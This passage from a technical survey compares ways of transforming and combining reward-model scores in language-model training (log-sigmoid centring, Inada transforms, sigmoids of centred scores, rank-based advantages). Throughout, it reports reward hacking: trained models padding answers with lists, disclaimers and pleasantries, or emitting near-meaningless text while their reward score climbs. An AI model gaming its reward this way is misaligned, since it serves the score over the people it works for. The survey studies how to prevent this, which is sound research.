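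A sum of logarithms has less of this fault than a weighted sum, because a response with wrong facts gets a low total whatever its evidence score. In their model, the probability that all criteria hold is the product of the separate scores, as it would be if the criteria were independent. But requiring every criterion to hold works badly when some criteria are conditional. For example, a criterion about medical disclaimers should count only if the response gives medical advice, so the developer has to leave it out of the sum otherwise.

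The AND also treats some different responses as equal. For example, probabilities of 0.9 and 0.9 give the same total as 0.81 and 1.0. *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls this "profile aliasing" and shows that it follows from collapsing several scores into one number with fixed weights. A concave curve changes which responses get the same total, but it can't prevent all such ties.

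In the running example, the reference for component A is 0, the group's median. Component B is a rubric score, not a Bradley–Terry score, but it can be treated as a probability that the response is good enough, so its transform is log B.

| Response | log sigmoid(A) | log B | Sum | GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.64 | −0.22 | −0.87 | +1.01 |
| 2 | −1.31 | −0.51 | −1.82 | −1.13 |
| 3 | −0.05 | −1.61 | −1.66 | −0.76 |
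| 4 | −0.74 | −0.11 | −0.85 | +1.05 |
| 5 | −0.69 | −0.69 | −1.39 | −0.15 |

Response 3, which had the highest plain sum, now ranks fourth because of its rubric score of 0.2. Raising its preference score from 3 to 300 adds only 0.05 to its total and leaves the other four totals unchanged.

### The original experiments

Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a PaLM-2-XXS model on the preferred responses in Anthropic's helpfulness data and used it as the starting policy. That dataset contains about 44,000 human comparisons between two assistant replies, and a companion dataset on harmlessness contains about 42,000. They trained a separate T5-base reward model with 220 million parameters on half of each dataset. Then they ran PPO for 20,000 steps at many KL weights to compare models that had moved equally far from the starting policy.

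A larger T5-XXL reward model and PaLM 2 medium, which compared pairs of responses directly, judged the results. According to both, the LSC-trained model won more often than the model trained on raw scores, for each property individually and at every KL divergence. The T5-XXL judge was trained on the same preference data as the training rewards, so it may share errors that come from the data. This is less of a worry because PaLM 2 gave the same result.

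LSC training also reduced reward hacking. Models trained on raw scores increasingly wrote helpful answers as lists and answered sensitive questions by recommending a doctor, lawyer or therapist. LSC training substantially reduced both patterns. At the same KL divergence, it also produced fewer responses with very high or very low scores.

Wang and colleagues trained for helpfulness and harmlessness together, comparing the sum of LSC scores with a weighted sum of raw scores that used the best of nine weights. A response won if it beat the starting model's median on both properties. The LSC sum won more often, and its helpfulness and harmlessness scores were more often similar to each other. It also won in a test without training, in which they sampled up to 191 responses from the starting model and kept the one with the highest combined score. In that test, and in training runs with a low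 KL divergence, the outputs stay too close to the starting model's to involve much reward hacking, so the advantage there probably comes from the LSC sum acting like a logical AND. The gap grew at high KL divergence. With raw scores, the model pushed harmlessness very high even though harmlessness had the smaller weight, and then exploited the helpfulness reward model more to keep its helpfulness score up.

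An ablation on helpfulness tested the two parts of LSC, centring and log-sigmoid, separately. Centring alone performed like the raw score, as expected from the derivation, because a constant that depends only on the prompt is absorbed into Z(x). Log-sigmoid alone, which is equivalent to using a reference of 0 for every prompt, did worse than the raw score. Bradley–Terry training leaves each prompt's reward level undetermined, so the responses to one prompt may all score far below 0, where the curve is nearly linear, while the responses to another all score far above 0, where it is flat.

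LSC also needs a lower KL weight. To reach similar KL divergences for helpfulness, Wang and colleagues set γ/(1 + γ) between 0.02 and 0.123 with LSC, and between 0.081 and 0.222 with raw scores. A developer who switches to LSC and keeps the old KL weight will therefore get a smaller policy update.

These models were small, and later evidence is less favourable. Fu and colleagues found that LSC did worse than a plain sigmoid of the centred score in a test with one reward component (covered in the section on sigmoids).

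### Choosing the reference

Wang and colleagues recommend a reference that represents a good response, that the model can reach, and at which the reward model still makes meaningful predictions. For harmlessness, they used variations of the sentence "I can't answer that". No stock sentence is helpful, so for helpfulness they used the 85th percentile of the starting model's helpfulness scores. A later section covers using quantiles as the reward itself.

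They estimated the percentile in three steps. They sampled 64 responses to each prompt from the starting model and scored them. They trained one model to predict the mean of these scores from the prompt and another to predict their standard deviation. Assuming a normal distribution, they then computed the reference as

r_ref(x) = predicted mean(x) + s × predicted standard deviation(x)

with s of about 0.7 for the 75th percentile and 1.04 for the 85th. The same two models provide any percentile, so the developer can change the reference without training new ones.

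Assuming that scores are normally distributed can put the reference at the wrong percentile. Suppose 90% of the responses to a prompt have normally distributed scores with a standard deviation of 1, and the other 10% are refusals that score five points lower. The refusals raise the overall standard deviation to 1.8, and the normal formula for the 85th percentile gives a score that is actually at the 92nd. Prompts that the model often refuses would get stricter references than intended.

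Wang and colleagues add the transformed components without weights and set priorities through the references. A component with a low reference saturates early, and training then concentrates on the others. For example, if a response scores 2 on a component, the slope is 0.12 with a reference of 0, 0.5 with a reference of 2, and 0.88 with a reference of 4. Raising the reference strengthens the component, but the slope can't exceed 1, and near that limit the component behaves like the raw score. A weight has no such limit and scales the slope equally at every score.

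In their experiments with both properties, they selected among samples using the starting model's median as the reference for each property. For PPO, they raised the helpfulness reference to the 75th percentile because the best raw-score baseline gave helpfulness a weight of 0.6. They say these choices are probably not optimal. They also see no clear interpretation for weights on the transformed scores, though whole-number weights do have one. A weight of 2 squares P(good), which gives the probability that two independent judges both approve.

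Subtracting a reference score does not fix a component's arbitrary units. For example, length in tokens is not on a log-odds scale, unlike a Bradley–Terry score. A response 300 tokens shorter than the reference would get a transformed score of −300, which would outweigh every other component, so a developer has to rescale such a component before using LSC.

An unweighted sum also doesn't favour the main task. In *Multi-Reward Hacking*, Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) studied training that combines correctness with an easier auxiliary reward such as brevity. Qwen3-4B trained on the simple sum of the two reached a pass@4 (success within four attempts) of 0.220. Their asymmetric alternative reached 0.581 and still shortened responses by 44% compared with training on correctness alone. They prove that, in a simplified version of GRPO, treating rewards symmetrically leads the model to favour the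 auxiliary reward whenever it is more reliably obtained. Saturation should weaken this effect once responses are short enough, but until then LSC rewards brevity and correctness equally.

### The Inada Reward Transformation

Economists have long used concave curves to describe satisfaction: a first loaf of bread matters more than a tenth. The Inada conditions formalise this by requiring that utility rises with consumption, that each extra unit adds less, and that the gain from an extra unit tends to zero at infinite consumption and to infinity at zero consumption. Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues (2025), in *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models*, built the Inada Reward Transformation (IRT) on this idea:

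- above the threshold τ: IRT(r) = U(r − τ + 1)
- at or below τ: IRT(r) = β × (r − τ)

where U(C) = (C^(1 − γ) − 1)/(1 − γ), or log C when γ = 1. The threshold τ marks a satisfactory score, β is the slope of the penalty below it, and γ, which here has nothing to do with the KL weight, sets how quickly the curve flattens above it. With γ = 0 and β = 1, the formula returns the raw score minus τ.

The lower branch is a straight line, so it does not meet the fourth Inada condition, which requires the slope to become infinite. With β = 2, the setting Maura-Rivero and colleagues chose, the slope is 2 below the threshold and 1 just above it. The table compares this setting, with γ = 1, to LSC.

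| Score minus reference or threshold | LSC | LSC slope | IRT | IRT slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | −4.02 | 0.98 | −8.00 | 2 |
| −2 | −2.13 | 0.88 | −4.00 | 2 |
| 0 | −0.69 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 2 below, 1 above |
| 2 | −0.13 | 0.12 | 1.10 | 0.33 |
| 4 | −0.02 | 0.02 | 1.61 | 0.20 |
| 100 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 4.62 | 0.01 |

IRT with γ = 1 has no upper limit, but the logarithm makes heavy tails lighter. If scores exceed t with probability 1/t³, their logarithms exceed t with probability e^(−3t), which is a light tail.

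Maura-Rivero and colleagues trained Gemma 2B on the same Anthropic data, with Gemma 2B reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness. They transformed only the harmlessness score and added the raw helpfulness score. A grid search on validation data selected β = 2, γ = 1 and τ = 0. Gemma 2 27B then compared the IRT model's responses with those of a baseline trained on the sum of raw scores. Excluding ties, the IRT model won 75% of the harmlessness comparisons and 52% of the helpfulness comparisons. Since 55% of the harmlessness comparisons were ties, it won about 34% of all of them and lost 11%. The baseline was easy to improve on because it had learned to append "I hope this helps!", a smiley face and a medical disclaimer even to an answer about surge protectors.

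Changing one parameter at a time gave these results on the test set:

| γ | β | Harmlessness win rate | Helpfulness win rate | Harmlessness ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.75 | 0.52 | 55% |
| 1 | 1 | 0.88 | 0.07 | 82% |
| 0 | 2 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 52% |

With β = 1, the model mostly evaded questions and its helpfulness collapsed. Maura-Rivero and colleagues conclude that the steeper penalty plays the central role, but the shape of the curve does not predict this collapse. With β = 1 and γ = 1, the slope on harmlessness never exceeds the baseline's slope of 1 and is lower above the threshold, so helpfulness should have gained influence.

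Their other grid results suggest that chance or unstable training explains much of the variation. When γ = 0 and β = 1, changing τ only adds a constant to every reward, which doesn't change the optimum of the training objective. Yet with τ at −10, −1 and 5, the validation win rates were 0.68, 0.48 and 0.68 for harmlessness and 0.50, 0.65 and 0.52 for helpfulness. The averages of the two rates ranged from 0.57 to 0.60, against 0.64 for the selected setting, which was the best of 24. The evidence that the curve itself helped is therefore weak.

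IRT also applies one threshold to all prompts. Maura-Rivero and colleagues present this as more principled and scalable than LSC's prompt-specific reference, and it avoids the 64 samples per prompt. But a single threshold reintroduces the problem that made log-sigmoid without centring fail in the earlier ablation, unless the reward model's level varies little between prompts.

### Soft minimums and geometric means

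LSC penalises a weak component by comparing it with a reference. Several recent methods compare the components of a response with one another instead. Montero, Jurczyk and Dhingra (2026), in *RVPO*, start from GDPO's z-scores Z₁ to Z_M for the M components and replace their average with a soft minimum:

advantage = −(1/k) × log( (1/M) Σⱼ exp(−k Zⱼ) )

The soft minimum approaches the average z-score as k approaches 0, and the lowest z-score as k becomes very large. In the running example, response 3 has z-scores of 1.71 and −1.46, which average 0.13. With k = 1 its soft minimum is −0.81, and it falls from third place to last.

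Montero and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models on medical questions, treating each prompt's 5 to 17 rubric criteria as separate reward components, and tested them on HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations. At 14 billion parameters, their method's best checkpoint averaged 0.254 over five runs, against 0.207 for GDPO. By the end of training the scores were 0.217 and 0.042, so most of the final gap came from GDPO's late collapse. At 7 billion parameters, their method again finished ahead of GDPO (0.152 against 0.022) but slightly behind plain GRPO with a single overall score from a judge model (0.160). On tool calling with two components, the final accuracies were about equal.

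The final score depends heavily on k. In single runs at 7 billion parameters, raising k from 0.5 to 2 during training gave a final score of 0.204, whereas starting at 1 gave 0.000. Montero and colleagues chose the schedule on the same benchmark they report, without a separate development set, but then used it unchanged at the other two model sizes.

A geometric mean is closely related to the LSC sum, because its logarithm is the average of the components' logarithms. It gives 0.9 for probabilities of 0.9 and 0.9, and 0.67 for 0.45 and 0.99. Its slope with respect to a component is the mean divided by M times that component's score, so improving the weakest component by a small amount again raises the reward most. *C-MORAL* (2026), a system for designing molecules, uses a geometric mean with GRPO after mapping each property to a score between 0 and 1. The geometric mean needs non-negative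 scores, which rules out z-scores. *GTAlign* (2025) takes the square root of the product of a user's benefit and the model's benefit, and chose this form partly because it is zero if either benefit is zero. However, while one score is zero, improving the others does not change the reward.

### Noise at the low end

All these methods are most sensitive to low scores, which can also be wrong. Below the reference, LSC passes on almost all of an error in a raw score, and IRT with β = 2 doubles it. LSC keeps a high outlier from distorting the rest of its group, but it has no lower bound, so a low outlier still can. If the reward model mistakenly gives response 2 in the running example a preference score of −100 instead of −1, its LSC total becomes −100.5. GRPO then gives it an advantage of −1.79, and the other four responses all get advantages between 0.43 and 0.46, whatever their quality.

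The problem is worse when a component is already a probability and the trainer takes its logarithm. Li and colleagues showed, for agents rewarded by a classifier, that a small error δ in a probability p becomes an error of about δ/p in log p. A judge's rubric score of exactly 0 becomes a reward of minus infinity unless the developer sets a minimum.

*PowerOPD* (2026) addresses the same divergence in distillation, where a model learns to match a teacher's probabilities and the usual reward is the difference of two logarithms. It replaces log p with p^α, where α > 0, which keeps the reward between −1 and 1. This curve belongs to the same family as the upper branch of IRT, with α = 1 − γ, and approaches the logarithm as α approaches 0. For α = 0.5, a fall in probability from 0.01 to 0.0001 lowers the reward by 0.09 instead of 4.6. Using this curve for reward components would limit the effect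 of a mistakenly low score, but the sum would no longer be the log-probability that a response is good on every component.

To test how noise affects their soft minimum, Montero and colleagues randomly flipped half of the judge's verdicts on the rubric criterion where a 3-billion-parameter model was weakest, which made those verdicts pure noise. The soft minimum gave this criterion 1.19 times an equal share of the weight, and a hard minimum gave it 2.10 times. HealthBench scores changed by less than 0.01. The errors were independent for each response, so the model had nothing consistent to learn from them. The test does not cover a judge that always marks down a certain style or topic, which a model could learn to avoid.

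## Sigmoids of centred scores

Leaving out LSC's logarithm gives the reward a lower bound as well as an upper one. Fu and colleagues call the resulting reward Preference as Reward (PAR):

u(x, y) = (1/M) Σₘ sigmoid(r(x, y) − r(x, yₘ))

Here r is a Bradley–Terry score, and y₁ to y_M are reference responses that the starting model writes to the same prompt.

### The shape of the curve

As in LSC, sigmoid(r − r_ref) is the reward model's estimated probability that people would prefer the response to the reference. With several references, PAR is the estimated probability that the response beats one of them picked at random. A PAR reward of 0.95 means an expected 19 wins in 20 comparisons.

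The reward always lies between 0 and 1. With one reference and d = r − r_ref, its slope is sigmoid(d) × (1 − sigmoid(d)), which is 0.25 at the reference and 0.018 four points above or below it. Training starts from the model that wrote the references, so d is initially close to 0 for a typical response, where the curve is steepest, and the slope falls as scores rise above the reference.

PAR's slope is LSC's slope multiplied by sigmoid(d). Far above the reference, sigmoid(d) is almost 1, so the two curves flatten at the same rate if they use the same reference. Far below the reference, LSC keeps a slope near 1 while PAR becomes flat.

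Averaging over references with different scores makes the curve less steep. If two references score −3 and 3, the slope halfway between them is 0.045, compared with 0.25 if both scored 0. Prompts whose reference scores vary a lot therefore get a wider transition.

In the running example, the reference for component A is again 0, the group's median. Component B already runs from 0 to 1, so the trainer can add it unchanged.

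| Response | sigmoid(A) | B | Sum | GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.525 | 0.8 | 1.325 | +0.85 |
| 2 | 0.269 | 0.6 | 0.869 | −1.29 |
| 3 | 0.953 | 0.2 | 1.153 | +0.04 |
| 4 | 0.475 | 0.9 | 1.375 | +1.08 |
| 5 | 0.500 | 0.5 | 1.000 | −0.68 |

Response 4 scores slightly higher than response 1. Response 3 is third, with an advantage close to zero, so training hardly changes its probability. The sigmoid reduces the standard deviation of component A from 1.52 to 0.25, close to B's 0.27, so the two components now contribute about equally. Raising response 3's preference score to 300 adds only 0.05 to its total. Lowering response 2's score to −100 subtracts 0.27, compared with about 99 under LSC.

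### PAR against other transforms

In the November 2026 version of their paper, Fu and colleagues trained Gemma2-2B with PPO for one pass through the prompts in about 33,000 examples from UltraFeedback, a dataset of prompts with preferred and rejected answers. Their reward model picked the preferred answer about 70% of the time on the test set. DeepSeek-V3 then judged each trained model against the starting model on the benchmark AlpacaEval 2.0, where the length-controlled win rate adjusts for differences in response length. It also graded the models from 0 to 10 on MT-Bench, a set of two-turn conversations.

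| Reward used in training | Length-controlled win rate | Average length | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 50.00% | 899 | 4.56 |
| Raw score | 0.10% | 2008 | 1.93 |
| Clipping to running mean ± one standard deviation | 0.00% | 3096 | 1.26 |
| Running z-score | 0.03% | 3183 | 1.51 |
| Running min-max scaling to [0, 1] | 66.98% | 1159 | 4.88 |
| LSC with the 85th percentile as reference | 47.56% | 1556 | 4.82 |
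| PAR | 70.81% | 1207 | 5.06 |

Training on the raw score badly degraded the model's output. Asked for presentation slides on chip design in aerospace, the model strung together technical and aerospace words with almost no meaning, while its reward-model score kept rising. Two methods that change the reward model itself did just as badly (0.00% each), but averaging the weights of five reward models gave 60.67%.

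Running z-scores and min-max scaling probably give very different results because they produce rewards of different sizes relative to the KL penalty. Both are linear, so the shape of a curve can't explain the difference. Tens of thousands of normally distributed scores span about eight standard deviations, so dividing by that range gives rewards about one-eighth as large as dividing by the standard deviation. The same KL penalty is then about eight times as strong relative to the reward.

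The same effect may explain part of PAR's success. Its slope never exceeds 0.25, so the KL weight of 0.005 that Fu and colleagues list for these runs restrains it at least as much as a weight of 0.02 restrains the raw score. In their separate test, raising the KL weight from 0.01 to 0.1 lowered the reward-model score but raised the win rate. The table therefore doesn't separate the effect of the sigmoid's shape from the effect of its scale.

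The table also compares models at the end of the epoch, after several had collapsed. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that PAR has only a limited effect on the win rate of the best checkpoint saved during training. Its main benefit is that a developer can stop training at many points and still get a good model. When they continued for a second epoch, the win rates of min-max scaling and the averaged reward model fell, while PAR's stayed high.

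### Centring, ceilings and a shifted sigmoid

Fu and colleagues conclude that a reward should be bounded, and that it should rise quickly at first and then level off. The evidence for bounds comes from the KL test above and the fixed-ceiling test in the clipping section.

Tests of the second rule compared several S-shaped curves with and without centring: the sigmoid, steeper versions of it, the hyperbolic tangent and a polynomial approximation. The centred versions consistently had higher win rates. With a single reference, PAR did much better than an uncentred sigmoid and about as well as it did with ten references. A single reference is noisy, but subtracting its score removes the prompt-dependent shift that Bradley–Terry training leaves undetermined.

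Another test used the curve sigmoid(3(d − 3)), which moves the steep part away from the starting point. Its slope is 0.0004 at d = 0, almost 700 times smaller than PAR's, and rises to 0.75 at d = 3. Win rates were lower early in training, and reward hacking followed later. Because the curve is both shifted and three times as steep as PAR's, the test doesn't show which change caused the late hacking.

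Fu and colleagues compared the reward model's preference probabilities with DeepSeek-V3's judgements and found that the two rose together up to a probability of about 0.8, after which the relationship weakened. This is a reason to level off the reward above that point. A sigmoid flattens in roughly the right region, but only gradually, and at a probability of 0.8 it still has 64% of its maximum slope.

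### Why LSC may have done worse here

In both papers, LSC beats the raw score. In Fu and colleagues' test, it also beat the starting model on MT-Bench, and its win rate without length control was 53.79%. But it fell well short of PAR, and because they report only one setting of LSC, any explanation for the gap is conjecture.

The KL weight is one possible explanation. For helpfulness, Wang and colleagues used weights of about 0.02 to 0.14 with LSC, 4 to 28 times the 0.005 that Fu and colleagues list. With a weaker penalty, the model can move further from its starting point, into responses that the reward model scores badly.

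The higher reference may add to this. If the scores for a prompt have a standard deviation of 2, their 85th percentile lies about 2.1 points above the mean. For very high scores, LSC is about eight times as steep as a sigmoid centred on the mean, so it keeps rewarding increases up to higher scores. The percentile estimate may also have been noisier, since Fu and colleagues used ten references per prompt by default instead of 64.

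LSC's large negative rewards may also have hurt, because PPO's critic has to learn to predict them. The two papers used different starting models, reward models and data, any of which could matter.

### Critics and the KL penalty

In PPO and A2C, the model's update depends on the difference between the return and the critic's prediction. The return is the reward for the response minus the KL penalties on its tokens. The critic is trained on squared error, so an error of 10 adds 100 times as much to its loss as an error of 1. Large rewards therefore make the critic's training unstable, and its errors affect the model's updates.

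Fu and colleagues prove that if every token's reward stays between −1 and 1, the variance of the return is at most 1/(1 − γ)², where γ is the discount applied to later rewards. With their γ of 0.999, this bound is one million, which is too loose to explain anything. A simpler and stronger argument is that PAR gives its reward only once, at the end of the response, and this reward lies between 0 and 1, so its variance cannot exceed 0.25. The KL penalties add some variance to the return.

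Another experiment compared PAR with the raw score on Anthropic's helpfulness data, using four base models and a different judge, GPT-5-nano. With PPO, the raw score led to reward hacking in three of the four models, and two of them collapsed. Gemma2-9B fell to a win rate of zero, while PAR stayed stable. With A2C, raw-score training of Gemma2-2B ended at a win rate of 0.40, against about 0.74 for PAR. Llama3.1-8B showed no clear collapse with either reward under A2C. Qwen3-4B-Base was stable under both algorithms.

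To check the GPT-5-nano judge, two of the paper's authors rated 200 comparisons from PAR runs with PPO. One preferred the trained model in 70.0% of cases and the other in 71.5%, close to the judge's 68.5%. The two agreed on 78% of the comparisons.

PAR made less difference with GRPO, which has no critic. Gemma2-2B and Gemma2-9B stayed fairly stable with either PAR or the raw score. With Llama3.1-8B, PAR reduced the decline, ending at about 0.62 against 0.52 for the raw score. With Qwen3-4B-Base, the raw score finished slightly ahead, at 0.84 against 0.81. Fu and colleagues take this as evidence that PAR works largely by stabilising the critic.

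GRPO differs in another way that could produce the same pattern. In their PPO and A2C implementations, the KL penalty is part of the reward, so a smaller reward makes the penalty relatively stronger. In their GRPO implementation, the penalty is a separate term in the loss and the trainer z-scores the rewards first, so shrinking all the rewards by the same factor has almost no effect. As with LSC, z-scoring also stretches small differences between saturated rewards back to full size.

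*Llama 2* (2023), an older system, reversed a sigmoid where PAR applies one, for a similar reason. Its safety and helpfulness reward scores had already passed through a sigmoid. For each response, the trainer used the safety score if the prompt looked risky or the safety score was below 0.15, and the helpfulness score otherwise. It then reversed the sigmoid and z-scored the result, which, according to the paper, made training more stable and balanced the reward better against the KL penalty. Those runs lasted only 200 to 400 steps, with early stopping on held-out prompts. That fits Fu and colleagues' finding that PAR matters most when training continues too long.

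### The temperature is a hidden weight

A sigmoid often includes a temperature T, as in sigmoid(d/T). Its slope at the reference is 1/(4T), so a higher temperature gives a flatter curve. The output stays between 0 and 1 for every T, and this shared range makes components look equally important even when they aren't. The table shows the sum of sigmoid(A/T) and component B at three temperatures. The standard deviation of B is 0.27 throughout.

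| Temperature | Standard deviation of sigmoid(A/T) | Responses, best to worst |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.39 | 1, 3, 4, 5, 2 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 4, 1, 3, 5, 2 |
| 10 | 0.04 | 4, 1, 2, 5, 3 |

Response 3 moves from second place to last even though the weights stay the same. Component A has about 1.4 times the influence of B at T = 0.1, and about one seventh of B's influence at T = 10.

The sigmoid of a Bradley–Terry score can be read as a preference probability only when T = 1. *RecoAtlas* (2026), a training environment for shopping recommendations, uses sigmoid(s/3) for its learned score s and warns that the result is not a calibrated probability. *Generator-Aligned Reward Modeling with Target-Aware Bounded Optimization for Visual Generation* (2026) uses a curve bounded only from above and sets its width to half the interquartile range of the scores that real images receive. The width therefore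 grows when a reward model uses larger units. For normally distributed scores, it is about two thirds of a standard deviation.

Length needs a data-based width even more, because tokens have no natural log-odds scale. Singh, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Think Right*, trained reasoning models with GRPO to use fewer tokens on easy problems. Correct answers earned a length reward based on

1 / (1 + exp((length − median)/(c × median)))

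with the median taken from recent responses to problems of similar difficulty. For a median of 4,000 tokens and c = 0.1, a response of 3,600 tokens gets 0.73 and one of 4,400 gets 0.27. With c = 0.5, they get 0.55 and 0.45, so the same difference in length counts for about a fifth as much.

On AIME, Qwen3-4B scored 27.6% before training, 45.5% after training with c = 0.1, 31.9% with c = 0.5, and 25.3% with a linear length reward. Singh and colleagues attribute the drop at c = 0.5 to a curve too flat to distinguish lengths. But their final length reward is the larger of the sigmoid and the linear score, which runs from 1 for the shortest recent response to 0 for the longest. If recent lengths ran from 2,000 to 10,000 tokens with a median of 4,000, the curve with c = 0.5 would lie below the linear score up to about 9,500 tokens, so the final reward would be almost the same as the linear one.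 The difference between 31.9% and 25.3% may therefore be partly chance.

Developers sometimes combine a high temperature with clipping to prevent saturation. *PAIR* (2026), a reward model for agents that act over many turns, uses T = 2, then clips the result to between 0.05 and 0.95. The paper says this guarantees that scores differ within a group. The clip can't do so alone, because responses that all score above 0.95 would all receive 0.95. It does keep scores far enough from 0 and 1 to let a separate bonus for improvement over earlier steps make a difference.

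### Sigmoids in a mixture

Fu and colleagues use one reward model at a time in their experiments. The closest they come to a second component is a penalty on overlong responses, which they subtract from the raw score before the sigmoid. With one component, the transform mainly determines how long training keeps pushing the score upwards, but with several it also sets how much each one counts. A method that prevents collapse with one component could therefore still weight several components poorly.

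Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, tested sigmoids on a real mixture, with each rubric criterion as a component. A judge model answers whether a response meets the criterion, and the raw score is the log-odds of "yes" against "no". A sigmoid turns this into the probability of "yes". A raw score of zero means "yes" and "no" are equally likely, but 57% to 94% of the probabilities, depending on the judge and dataset, were above 0.98 or below 0.02.

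The sum is then close to a count of "yes" answers. The sum of sigmoids ranked the better of two responses first in at most 15% of the cases where that response had fewer "yes" answers. A midpoint fixed at zero also works badly when a judge is strict. In one group of 24 scores, the sigmoid put 18 below 0.3, though some of them were among the group's highest.

Fan and colleagues tried temperatures from 0.25 to 32 and measured the share of groups in which each method ranked every response correctly. With Mistral-7B as judge on one dataset, the share was 48.0% at T = 0.25, 74.6% at T = 1 and 75.3% at T = 32. The raw sum also reached 75.3%. A very low temperature turns the sigmoid into a yes-or-no count, and a very high one makes it almost a straight line.

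The paper's own method clips the scores to bounds computed for each group. It pools the scores of all responses on all criteria, splits the sorted list into a low and a high cluster, and uses the two medians as bounds. Each median halves its cluster, so about half the scores lie on or beyond a bound, and clipping preserves the exact distances between the others. The method ranked 77.2% of the groups correctly in the same test.

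They then used the rewards to train Mistral-7B with GRPO on writing prompts with 31 or 32 criteria each. The table gives WritingBench scores, on a scale from 10 to 100, averaged over three training runs.

| Reward | WritingBench score |
|---|---|
| No training | 43.3 |
| Average of raw scores | 45.8 |
| Average of sigmoids | 48.5 |
| Average of scores clipped at group bounds | 52.2 |

The sigmoids trained a better model than the raw scores, even though they had ranked groups slightly less accurately in three of four tests. Ranking accuracy on fixed responses is therefore a poor guide to training results. Fan and colleagues tried only uncentred sigmoids. Centring made a large difference in Fu and colleagues' tests, so Fan and colleagues' results don't show whether PAR would match group-based clipping in a mixture.

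### What saturation costs

A sigmoid hardly distinguishes bad responses from terrible ones. Scores four and eight points below the reference become 0.018 and 0.0003, a difference of 0.018. Near the reference, a change of 0.07 points in the raw score has the same effect. When components are summed, a slightly better rubric score can therefore compensate for much greater harm if both responses are already far below the reference on harmlessness. LSC keeps the same two scores about four points apart, at −4.02 and −8.00.

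PAR also gives the policy little incentive to improve its worst responses. The slope is only 0.007 five points below the reference, so a small improvement there barely raises the reward. Fu and colleagues' second rule is that the reward should rise quickly at low scores, but under PAR it does so only near the reference. If a developer sets a high reference, or the starting model does badly on some prompts, most responses may begin on the flat part of the curve.

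The same happens at the top. Scores four and eight points above the reference become 0.982 and 0.9997, so a good response and an excellent one get almost the same reward.

Some developers handle the worst cases separately. In *RecoAtlas*, an invalid list of recommendations gets a reward of −1, while the sigmoid keeps every valid list above 0, so even the worst valid list scores at least one point higher.

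## Replacing scores with their rank in the group

A sigmoid needs a reference and a temperature, and both can change which response wins. A rank transform needs neither. The trainer sorts the responses in a group by score, discards the scores, and gives each response a value that depends only on its place in the order. Choi, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *GOPO*, use these values directly as advantages. Their method, Group Ordinal Policy Optimization, keeps the rest of GRPO and replaces the z-score with

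advantageᵢ = 2 − (rankᵢ − 1) × 4/(G − 1)

The method ranks the G responses from best (rank 1) to worst (rank G) and gives them evenly spaced values from 2 down to −2. In a group of eight, the values are ±2, ±1.43, ±0.86 and ±0.29. Choi and colleagues chose these limits to match two standard deviations of a z-score.

### Ranks in the running example

Choi and colleagues rank a single reward-model score. The table extends their formula to two components by ranking each separately and adding the results.

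| Response | Component A | Rank value of A | Component B | Rank value of B | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.8 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | −1.0 | −2 | 0.6 | 0 | −2 |
| 3 | 3.0 | 2 | 0.2 | −2 | 0 |
| 4 | −0.1 | −1 | 0.9 | 2 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.0 | 0 | 0.5 | −1 | −1 |

With ranks, response 1 comes first, whereas response 3 won under raw scores and response 4 under separate z-scores. Raising response 3's preference score from 3 to 300 or lowering response 2's from −1 to −100 doesn't change the table. As long as no scores tie, both components consist of the same five numbers after ranking, so they have the same standard deviation and the same influence on the sum.

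The trainer has to rank the components before adding them. If it adds the raw scores and ranks the totals, response 3 still gets 2, because component A has already determined the order of the totals.

A rank is also a count of wins, so a response that beats w of the other G − 1 responses gets 4w/(G − 1) − 2. PAR also estimates a share of wins, but it treats a lead of 0.2 points as 0.55 of a win, whereas a rank transform treats any lead as a whole win. PAR's references stay fixed, while the other responses in a ranked group improve along with the model, and the best response always gets 2. Ranks therefore bound each advantage but not how far training can raise the raw score. Limiting the raw score requires something else, such as a KL penalty, early stopping, or ranking against a fixed set of responses, as described in the section on quantiles.

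### Rules for ties

GOPO's formula needs a strict order, with no ties. Preference scores rarely tie, but rubric scores, yes-or-no checks and clipped scores often do. If two of five responses pass a check and three fail it, three common rules for handling ties give different values.

| Rule for tied scores | Two that pass | Three that fail |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the order in which the sort leaves them | 2, 1 | 0, −1, −2 |
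| Count the responses that score lower | 1, 1 | −2, −2, −2 |
| Average the places that the tied responses occupy | 1.5, 1.5 | −1, −1, −1 |

estorch, a software library for the optimisation methods described below, follows the first rule because it simply sorts the scores. Equal responses then get different values by accident. If all five responses pass, one of them still gets 2 and another −2, so a component that should contribute nothing adds noise at full strength.

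The second rule, from *Learning Synthetic Environments and Reward Networks for Reinforcement Learning* (2022), defines a rank as the number of candidates with a lower score. Tied responses get equal values, but here the values add up to −4 instead of zero, so the trainer has to subtract their mean.

Averaging tied ranks avoids both problems. The values always add up to zero, and if every score in a group ties, every response gets zero. For right-or-wrong scores, if k of G responses pass, each pass gets 2(G − k)/(G − 1) and each failure gets −2k/(G − 1). These are the scores minus their mean, multiplied by the constant 2G/(G − 1). Average ranks therefore treat right-or-wrong scores as Dr. GRPO does, without GRPO's extra weight on lopsided groups. If one of 16 responses passes, it gets 2 and each failure gets −0.13, compared with 3.75 and −0.25 for z-scores.

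### Evolution strategies ranked scores first

The rank transform is older than language-model training. Evolution strategies are a family of methods that optimise a model without computing gradients through it. At each step they add random noise to the model's parameters to create a population of slightly different models, score each one, and move the parameters towards the noise that scored well:

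θ ← θ + α/(nσ) × Σᵢ Fᵢ εᵢ

εᵢ is the noise added to model i, σ is the size of the noise, α is the learning rate, n is the population size, and Fᵢ is model i's score, or "fitness". Fitness has the same role as the advantage in GRPO, so one extreme value can also dominate the step.

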